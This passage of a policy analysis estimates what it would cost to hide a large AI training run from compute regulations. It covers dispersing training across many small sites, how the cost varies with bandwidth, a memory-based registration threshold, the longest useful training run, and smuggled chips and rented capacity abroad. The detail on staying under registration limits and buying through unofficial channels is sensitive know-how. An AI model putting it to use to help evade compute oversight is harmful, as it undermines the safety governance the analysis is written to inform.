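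A single cluster has no dispersal losses and can hold a model of the optimal size, so its number of operations equals its quality-adjusted compute. A cluster matching the 10^26-operation run would need 2.1 × 10^25 operations and cost about $21 million. The evader pays $3.8 billion, about 180 times as much.

| Effective compute | Dispersed cost | Cost of an equally good cluster | Losses in η | Model too small | Costlier chips | Waiting | Total multiple |
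|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | $6.4 million | 2.70 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million | $12 million | 6.56 | 3.11 | 1.78 | 1 | 36 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | $21 million | 2.54 | 4.71 | 1 | 15 | 180 |

The total is the product of the four columns before it. "Costlier chips" appears in the two middle rows because the evader in those rows chooses chips with more memory relative to their speed, which hold a larger model but cost more per operation.

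The "waiting" column is an inference from Rahman's figures. In 740 days, each site could perform 8.1 × 10^23 operations, so 4,706 sites could perform 3.8 × 10^27. The run performs only 2.5 × 10^26, a fifteenth of that. The 2,880-site run falls short by the same factor, while every run in which each site holds a whole model performs as many operations as its hardware allows. Both runs with the shortfall split each model between two sites and synchronize every three steps, so they send far more data than the others. The shortfall probably arises because their chips spend about 93 percent of the time waiting for the network. The published efficiency factor, η, does not include this loss, which is why it looks better at 4,706 sites than at 34.

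Above a few hundred sites, all of the evader's options are bad, and the least expensive is to buy chips that sit idle most of the time. Synchronizing the sites less often would let thousands of copies of the model diverge, and holding a whole model at each site would require an even smaller model.

The multiples are based on both sides taking 740 days and paying the same price for chips, but a lawful developer would normally use more chips, finish in months and then use the chips for other work. Rahman also searched for the cheapest way to reach a given level of effective compute. An evader who cared only about the quality of the model might find a cheaper design than the one in the table, which would lower the multiple.

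A factor of 180 is still large enough to change what a sensible evader would do. The single cluster in the last row has about 420 H100s, while the dispersed run has 75,000. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that 1,000 chips is an unclear case, and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that controlled its own territory could well prefer to hide one building with 420 chips. Very small sites offer deniability instead, because an inspector who finds one sees only a legal number of chips. Somewhat larger sites would be a compromise between the two, and Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly when such sites are possible.

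### How the cost depends on internet speed

Rahman varied the connection speed for one target, 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The last column compares each run with a single cluster of equal quality, using the same method as before.

| Link speed | Sites | Synchronization interval (steps) | η | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 4 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10^24 | $2.8 billion | 290 |
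| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 61 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10^24 | $119 million | 19 |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 19 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million | 4.8 |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 7 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10^24 | $19 million | 4.1 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 2 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10^24 | $13 million | 2.3 |

Faster links let the sites synchronize more often, so their copies of the model have less time to diverge. A gigabit connection cuts the hardware cost by more than half compared with 100 megabits per second, for nearly the same model quality. Latency makes no significant difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal's round trip.

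At 10 megabits per second, the cheapest design again splits each model between two sites. Its chips perform about a hundredth of the operations they could, compared with a fifteenth for similar designs at 100 megabits per second. This supports the explanation that the chips are waiting for the network.

The sensitivity to bandwidth weakens the case for 100 megabits per second as the central assumption, because an evader who puts more than $700,000 of hardware in a building can afford a faster connection. Rahman makes this point when dismissing bandwidth caps as a countermeasure. Limiting everyone's internet speed would be politically unacceptable, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. The assumption is still reasonable for a household connection. With average American connections, which upload at 57 megabits per second and download at 310, the run costs the same $31 million,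 and with average Chinese ones it costs $34 million.

Rahman's published results do not include a 10^26 run on faster links, but its cost can be roughly estimated. Waiting accounts for a factor of 15 in the run's $3.8 billion cost, and it fell about sevenfold between 10 and 100 megabits per second. If it fell sevenfold again at a gigabit, the cost would drop to something over $500 million. The model would still be far too small, and the evader would still pay about 25 times as much as a single cluster would cost. But much of the multibillion-dollar deterrent would disappear with a faster connection, which an ordinary internet subscription can provide.

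### Adding memory to the registration threshold

The treaty proposal's definition of a cluster includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart, so splitting a run across unregistered sites would be illegal. It also covers chips whose connections total more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's staff chose that threshold because it is below the speed of the links in AI hardware and above that of almost any household's internet connection, and they expected consumer connections to be too slow for training a large model.

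In April 2026 MIRI announced an amendment requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster is slower than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the previous definition had "a sort of loophole", because an evader caught with one small site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

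A threshold based only on speed lets an evader fit a larger model in each site by using chips with more memory. By Rahman's figures, the amendment would reduce the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader would then have to accept a smaller, more overtrained model or split the model among sites.

MIRI has published two estimates of the effect, and in both the evader would need about five times as many sites. In the paper, the cost of a 10^25 run rises by roughly 50 percent, while the April post says the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Either figure implies that each site would cost much less than before, since five times as many sites at the old price would cost five times as much. This is plausible, because a memory limit allows only 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips at a site where a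 speed limit allows 50. Five times as many sites with a third as many chips each would cost about 1.6 times as much, which falls between the two estimates.

However, the limit does not raise costs at either end of Rahman's table. The sites in the runs for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the amendment would leave their costs at $1.6 million and $3.8 billion. This weakens the claim about frontier-scale models and is also a problem for the treaty, whose ban begins at 10^24 FLOP. The limit raises costs for runs in between, but its effect there depends on bandwidth. At 300 megabits per second or more, the cheapest sites for a 10^25 FLOP run also comply with the limit.

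The amendment would also affect some lawful owners. Rahman expects the burden to be small, because research workstations and standard eight-chip servers have at most about half the permitted memory. But 17 A100s would exceed the limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. They cost around $120,000 at Rahman's prices, which a university department could afford. The old definition would not have covered that department until it owned more than 50 A100s.

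A memory limit is still worth having if detection depends on the number of sites. Between the two ends of the table, it forces the evader to buy, house and maintain equipment in more places. However, MIRI has not made the change in all its material. Its *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, published a month after the April post, gives the registration threshold as 16 H100-equivalents without mentioning memory.

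### How reliable the figures are

The penalties in η come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. These extrapolations are typically pessimistic. Rahman considers the finding that dispersed training can exceed the thresholds robust, but warns that exact values above 10^26 FLOP are substantially uncertain.

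Epoch AI's estimates provide a partial check on Rahman's simulation. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as one, and by extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. The same extrapolation gives a factor of 2.0 for 34 sites and 3.5 for 625, compared with 2.7 and 6.6 in Rahman's simulation, so the two differ by less than a factor of two. But both rely on the experiments by Charles and colleagues, so both would be wrong if the trend changed at larger numbers of copies.

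Rahman also compared the simulator with Covenant-72B, which came out after the simulator's first version. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates much further than Rahman had assumed, so Rahman raised the default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. Rahman counts the finished model's quality as validation of the simulator, because the model matched LLaMA-2-70B with far fewer training tokens. The agreement is encouraging, but the two models had different training data, so comparing them can't confirm a compression loss as small as 1 percent.

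Splitting a model among sites is the least tested part. With each model split among eight sites and conservative assumptions about compressing activations, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites is 49 percent below Rahman's best guess. The 10^26 run in the table splits each model between only two sites, so its loss should be smaller.

The size penalty relies on the Chinchilla formula, which was derived from models with up to 280 billion parameters and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The largest simulated runs use about 400 times as many operations, so Rahman says the quality-adjusted figures may be too high or too low. The number of sites and the hardware costs do not depend on the formula.

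Data is a more serious difficulty for the evader than Rahman suggests. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of good text, and Rahman says the largest runs would need "tens of trillions" of unique tokens, but the relation *C* = 6*ND* gives a much higher number. The 10^26 run performs 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a model of 180 billion parameters, which requires about 235 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. The 625-site run needs about 166 trillion. The 10^25 run needs 29 trillion, which is much closer to Meta's total.

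An evader without that much text would have to train on the same text repeatedly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the harm from repetition grew faster than the number of repetitions, and earlier formulas increasingly underestimated it. The harm also grew with the size of the model relative to its unique data, so the evader's undersized models would be less vulnerable than full-sized ones. Rahman expects repetition to reduce quality "moderately". That may be optimistic for 15 passes through a corpus like Llama's, so the last row's 2.1 × 10^25 is better read as an upper estimate.

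MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for anyone with a reason to build frontier AI. That judgment is based only on hardware costs. Rahman's prices cover chips, servers and networking at ordinary market rates, and exclude electricity, premises, staff and any acquisition premium. A lawful developer also pays for electricity, premises and staff, but for 420 chips in one building rather than 75,000 chips in 4,706 buildings.

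## How long a hidden training run can last

An evader can use fewer chips by training for longer. Each chip performs twice as many operations in two years as in one, so doubling the length of the run at least halves the number of chips needed. The reduction is often larger, because a run with fewer sites also wastes less compute. The evader in Rahman's simulation trains for 740 days for this reason. Extending the run eventually stops helping, because a competitor who starts much later with better chips and methods can finish a better model first.

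### Deriving the limit

In *The Longest Training Run*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) calculated when that happens for a developer who has a fixed deadline and must decide when to buy chips and start training. Waiting gets the developer more computing power for the same money but leaves less time to train.

Suppose the deadline is *Y* years away and the run lasts *T* years, so the developer waits *Y* − *T* years before buying. If chip performance per dollar grows at a rate *g*, the compute that each dollar yields by the deadline is proportional to

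*F* = *T* × e^(*g*(*Y* − *T*))

Making the run slightly longer raises the first factor by a proportion 1/*T* for each unit of added time and lowers the second by a proportion *g*. The gain and the loss balance when 1/*T* = *g*, so the best length is *T* = 1/*g*. Better training methods and bigger budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

*T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

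Here *g*_H is the growth rate of hardware efficiency, *g*_S that of software efficiency and *g*_I that of investment. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so software that improves threefold a year has a *g*_S of ln 3, or about 1.10. *T* does not depend on the deadline. A run longer than *T* achieves less than one that starts later and ends on the same day.

Using growth rates from 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that a training run should last at most 3.55 years if only hardware improves, and 1.22 years if software improves too. They give a limit of 2.52 months if spending also grows, but this looks like an arithmetic error, because their own rates imply about 6.4 months.

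The investment term applies only if the developer commits all its money at the start. Sevilla and colleagues show that the term disappears if the developer can add chips during the run, because it then has no reason to wait for a larger budget. Epoch AI left the term out of a later update for this reason and arrived at 8.6 months. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites join a run in progress, so an evader could probably ignore the term too.

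### Rahman's two cases

Rahman applies the formula to an unregulated world and to one under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

| | Unregulated: yearly growth | Logarithm | Under the treaty: yearly growth | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.37 times | 0.315 | 6% | 0.058 |
| Software efficiency | 3 times | 1.099 | 50% | 0.405 |
| Investment | 3.5 times | 1.253 | 3% | 0.030 |
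| Sum | | 2.666 | | 0.493 |
| Longest useful run | | 0.375 years (4.5 months) | | 2.03 years (740 days) |

Without regulation, a 12-month run would yield half as much effective compute as a 4.5-month run that ended on the same day.

The treaty is meant to stop progress in AI hardware and algorithms completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and chose the growth rates after corresponding with the treaty's designers. The result depends mostly on software, which makes up four-fifths of the sum. The limit would be about ten months if software kept improving threefold a year despite the treaty, and more than 11 years if it stopped improving.

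Some evidence suggests that a cap on training compute would slow software progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade grow with the scale of training. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold, or about 35 percent a year. Developers who could no longer scale up would lose the part of measured progress that comes from scaling. However, the paper's experiments used far less compute than the treaty would allow. Better training data also improves software efficiency, and a compute cap would do less to prevent that.

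### Growth rates in late 2026

Rahman's figures for the unregulated world need updating, mainly for software. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, and still estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. The training cost estimate is consistent with growth in total compute spending, which Epoch AI finds is fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

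Estimates of software progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. This is the relevant rate for an evader trying to reproduce a model that others have already built.

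| Software growth per year | Limit with investment growth | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.4 months | 8.0 months |
| 6 times | 3.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | 3.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 60 times | 2.1 months | 2.7 months |

All four rows use the new hardware figure, which on its own barely changes Rahman's result. With software improving sixfold to tenfold a year, the run length in the first case falls from 4.5 months to between 3 and 3.5.

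The limit may be shrinking further. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in compute did not explain it. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. But an evader gains nothing by waiting for methods that a company keeps secret, so the evader's limit depends on what it can learn from publications, leaks or its own research.

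Hardware also improves less smoothly than the formula assumes. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly grew from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An evader who buys just after a new generation arrives can train for longer than the formula suggests before better chips are available.

### A slower field allows longer runs

The treaty would lengthen the longest useful training run more than fivefold, from 4.5 months to 740 days, so an evader would need far fewer sites. By Rahman's efficiency figures, reaching 10^25 FLOP of effective compute takes 34 small sites in 740 days but would take around 400 in 4.5 months.

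The slowdown also has a drawback for the evader. At Rahman's unregulated growth rates for hardware and software, a developer with a fixed budget could wait 16 months, train for eight and a half, and get about 2.3 times as much effective compute as an evader under the treaty gets by training for the full two years. The evader trains for longer because waiting would bring so little improvement. Its model is weaker than it could have been without the slowdown, but its operation is small and its model stays competitive for longer.

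Rahman argues that longer operations are easier to catch, which pushes evaders toward shorter runs. Rahman adds that even in six months, the simulated runs would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That is wrong for the runs designed to just reach each threshold in 740 days. In six months, the two-site run would perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of the treaty's limit, and the 4,706-site run would fall short of California's threshold. Rahman's seven-site run would still exceed the treaty's limit, with about 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

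To reach the same effective compute in six months, the evader needs many more sites:

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Sites in 740 days | Hardware cost | Sites in six months | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | about 9 | $8 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | about 270 | $240 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | about 25,000 | $20 billion |

The six-month figures are estimates that assume efficiency keeps falling as sites are added, following the trend between Rahman's published runs. The last row is the least certain because it extends that trend well beyond the simulation. Finishing the 10^25 run in a quarter of the time takes eight times as many sites. It would take only four times as many if efficiency stayed the same, but the additional copies of the model reduce efficiency.

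A shorter run is therefore not necessarily safer. The 10^25 run involves about 25,000 site-days (one site operating for one day) if it lasts 740 days and 49,000 if it lasts six months. If every site had the same daily chance of discovery, the six-month run would be almost twice as exposed. It would be safer only if the main danger depended on the run's length rather than the number of sites, as with an insider who knows about the whole project and might talk at any time. Rahman acknowledges that these pressures conflict and expects some evaders, including those with the most capable models, to train for as long as the formula allows.

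An evader worried about exposure could also wait, then train quickly. Under the treaty's growth rates, a six-month run that begins after an 18-month wait yields about half as much effective compute as a 740-day run ending on the same day, in a quarter of the training time. Software improvements during the wait would cut the number of sites needed for the 10^25 run from 270 to a little over 100, and there would be no sites to find during the wait itself. This strategy works only if the evader can get the improved methods, which is another reason for the treaty to restrict research as well as chips.

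### Wear, lost value and delay

The formula treats chips as if they never fail, but failures matter little over two years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that one computing center replaced 0.36 percent of its A100 chips and 0.82 percent of its H100s per year, though the H100 figure rests on only about two replacements in 146 days. At the H100 rate, an evader with 34 sites would have to replace about nine of its 544 chips during a 740-day run. Interruptions would be much more common. At Meta's rate when training Llama 3.1-405B, a fault would stop work at one site or another about every four days, though a restart fixes most memory errors.

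Chips lose value much faster than they wear out. If performance per dollar kept growing at the current 49 percent a year, a dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much performance after 740 days, and the evader's chips would be worth less than half of what they cost. At the treaty's assumed rate of 6 percent, they would lose only about 11 percent of their value. The slowdown that makes a long run worthwhile therefore also preserves most of the chips' value.

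A lawful developer can recover some of the cost of its chips by using them for other work after a short run. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that the formula omits this and so overstates the cost of buying many chips for a short run. An evader could reuse its chips only in secret, or try to sell them to someone who won't ask where they came from.

The same study tested the formula on 95 past training runs. The longest took six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit, but developers did not seem to choose run lengths the way the formula assumes. Their chips were on average two and a half years out of date. In a later comment on the study, a researcher at Epoch AI explained that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expects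 a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms keep improving quickly.

The evader's loss from delay depends on why it wants the model. A company that hides a run from a reporting rule loses sales while its competitors release new models. A state that wants a military advantage must wait for it until the run ends. In the comparison from the first section, a longer run reduces *E*, the extra cost of hidden training, but it also reduces *V*, the value of the forbidden activity. If that value halved with every year of delay, a two-year run would reduce it by three-quarters.

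Rivals' progress makes the delay more damaging. Even by the end of a run of the length the formula recommends, a developer starting afresh could make training progress 2.7 times as fast, because growth at rate *g* for 1/*g* years always multiplies by e. In the unregulated world, a 740-day run would end much further behind, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and would increase about 26-fold in that time, before counting any improvement in software. A two-year hidden run therefore makes little sense for a company evading the European or Californian rules to compete with lawful developers.

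The treaty bars its members from training above 10^24 FLOP, so an evader's only competitors above that limit are other evaders and countries that have not joined. If a major AI power stayed out of the treaty and kept developing at today's pace, an evader competing with it would again have months rather than years to finish a useful run.

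## Prices paid for chips and cloud capacity outside recorded channels

Rahman's hardware costs assume that the evader buys chips at ordinary market prices. An evader who wants no record of the purchase usually has to pay a premium, and the best evidence of its size comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have kept buying them from unofficial sellers, and journalists have often reported the prices.

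### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The premium for banned chips in China has both fallen and risen. In 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen offered Reuters reporters small numbers of A100 chips at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to a Reuters article that TechPowerUp quotes. Supply later became so plentiful that renting banned chips cost less in China than in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, published during the Biden administration, cites a Financial Times finding that Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s. By mid-2025, sellers were again charging a premium, about 50 percent above American prices, for racks of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*.

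A reported premium depends heavily on the price chosen for comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025, lists two bulk deals with known resale values. In one, 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the maker's price sold for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. The buyers paid similar prices per chip, about $51,500 and $47,900. The premiums differ mainly because the assumed maker's price was $25,000 per chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second.

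The most complete price record is for the B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Four industry sources gave Reuters the prices for late 2025 and April 2026, in a report published by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports the Financial Times figure for mid-2026. Traders gave the autumn prices to Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, for *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"). The November prices come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

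| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | In dollars | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $0.56 million | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.8 | The Standard |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.0 to 2.8 | Thubron |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 | Caijing |
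| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Early November 2026 | not given | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | not given | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

Reuters put the American price at about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April 2026. The Financial Times puts it at about $400,000, and this difference between the sources explains the range for mid-2026.

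In late 2025 the premium was about 13 percent. That price may have included China's 13 percent value-added tax, since a contract that Caijing saw in September 2026 quoted a price including tax. If so, sellers were charging almost no premium. A year later they were asking five or six times the American price.

The most recent prices are the least certain because most are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. One broker told Caijing that he had spent almost two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal. He had once waited outside a hotel with 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen looking for the owner of some B300 servers.

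Old hardware has become expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. The A100's price rose by a larger factor than the B300's over the same period, which matters to an evader with small sites, who might want A100s for their memory.

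### What moves the premium

Prices rose sharply in the spring, just after enforcement became stricter. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers. He pleaded not guilty. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the price rise mainly to this case, which it says frightened brokers and shippers throughout the trade. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations.

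Other factors also pushed up prices in the same months. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times as high as in December, so they badly needed chips. Chinese customs officers blocked the H200, a chip that Washington had approved for export, and Huawei could not make enough of its own chips to replace it. A worldwide memory shortage made all AI hardware more expensive. It is therefore impossible to tell from these prices how much of the increase came from enforcement. The earlier periods are more informative, because the premium was small or absent even though the export ban was already in force, which suggests that the ban was not reducing supply much at the time.

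Middlemen take part of the premium, though individual brokers may get very little. One broker told Caijing that he would have earned about 33,500 yuan per server, roughly 0.2 percent of the price in September. The large profits went to trading companies outside China.

Buyers also pay more to avoid the risks of waiting for delivery. In early September, a server due in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million yuan, about a third less than one already in Shenzhen. A buyer who chose the lower price risked the server being seized on the way or the seller breaking the contract. In an example from Caijing, a seller agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan, and the price in Shenzhen then rises to 13 million. The seller can pay a 30 percent penalty, sell to someone else and still make 3.9 million yuan more than by keeping the agreement. Courts are unlikely to protect the buyer of smuggled goods.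 In a similar trade in memory chips, an intermediary disappeared with more than 8 million yuan, and the buyer bore the loss. Someone evading compute oversight would face the same risks, and a seller who broke the contract would still know about the attempted purchase.

Smuggled servers also come without a warranty or repairs, because Nvidia refuses to support them. At the H100 replacement rate that Zeoli reported, replacing individual chips that fail over 740 days would add less than 2 percent to the original price, which explains almost none of a fivefold premium. The loss of support probably matters more in large linked systems, where faults are harder to find.

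Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning restricted hardware because they fear US sanctions, so they rent it from firms willing to own it. In April 2026, the rent for a B300 server reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.65 per chip-hour. At that rate, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would need just over three years to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity. A Financial Times survey found that by mid-2026 rents in China matched or exceeded those in the US.

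The buyer may recover the premium by reselling the hardware. Someone who bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 could have asked more than 17 million for it the following October. The owner of a data center in Guizhou told Caijing that her greatest regret was not buying more servers while they were cheap. But if Washington relaxed its controls, a server bought for 17 million yuan might be worth a quarter of that. The cost of the premium to an evader therefore depends on the hardware's resale price after the run, and on whether the evader could sell it without revealing what it had done.

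### How many chips get through

Prices alone cannot show how much hardware is available. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate excludes capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad.

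One of the two methods Epoch AI used to reach this number starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

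The second method estimates sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and raised the total to include the rest, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two methods give similar answers, which makes the estimate more convincing, but they are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same cases. Epoch AI combined the results by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the interval and raises the median. If both methods share an error, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

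The first method depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists eventually discover. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Epoch AI had no direct measurement of this rate for chip smuggling, so it drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Lowering the rate from 80 percent to 10 percent would multiply the estimated total by eight.

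Two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and one involving Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged capacity. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established that the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the trade.

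The 25 percent rate measures how much of the trade is discovered, often long afterward, when one arrest reveals a smuggler's earlier sales. It is not an individual evader's chance of getting caught, and it gives little information about a buyer of a few dozen chips. All the known diversion cases also went through middlemen, so investigators could find the seller without learning what the final owner did with the chips.

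Two earlier estimates gave lower totals. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated smuggling for 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended their work to 2025. The brackets show 90 percent intervals.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
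| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers were moving newer and faster chips. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its second method on the CNAS model.

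### Renting capacity abroad

For years, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia chips could rent them in another country without breaking US law. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) says that Chinese firms came to dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia.

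Renting is also far cheaper than buying a smuggled server. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 per hour for one B300 chip on 24 November. At that price, renting eight chips for 740 days would cost about $1.0 million, less than a third of the highest asking price in Shenzhen. The customer would not pay separately for electricity and premises, but the provider would know who was paying and how much computing power they used.

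A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this option. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Those already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

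The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

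That is low by the standards of commercial AI, and Garcia Herrero thinks it covers almost any AI data center. But it is high for a limit on training. At 40 percent of full speed, 750 H100s could reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 19 days. In 740 days they could reach about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European training threshold.

The rule addresses one way of dividing a run by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share work over a network. It also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips. But it counts capacity by facility, so it does not directly prevent compute structuring among unconnected cloud companies. Because it depends on a customer's nationality, it also would not affect an American or European developer hiding a run from its own government.

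Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals. Downing reported in early November that the company was requiring cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese customers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that after the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

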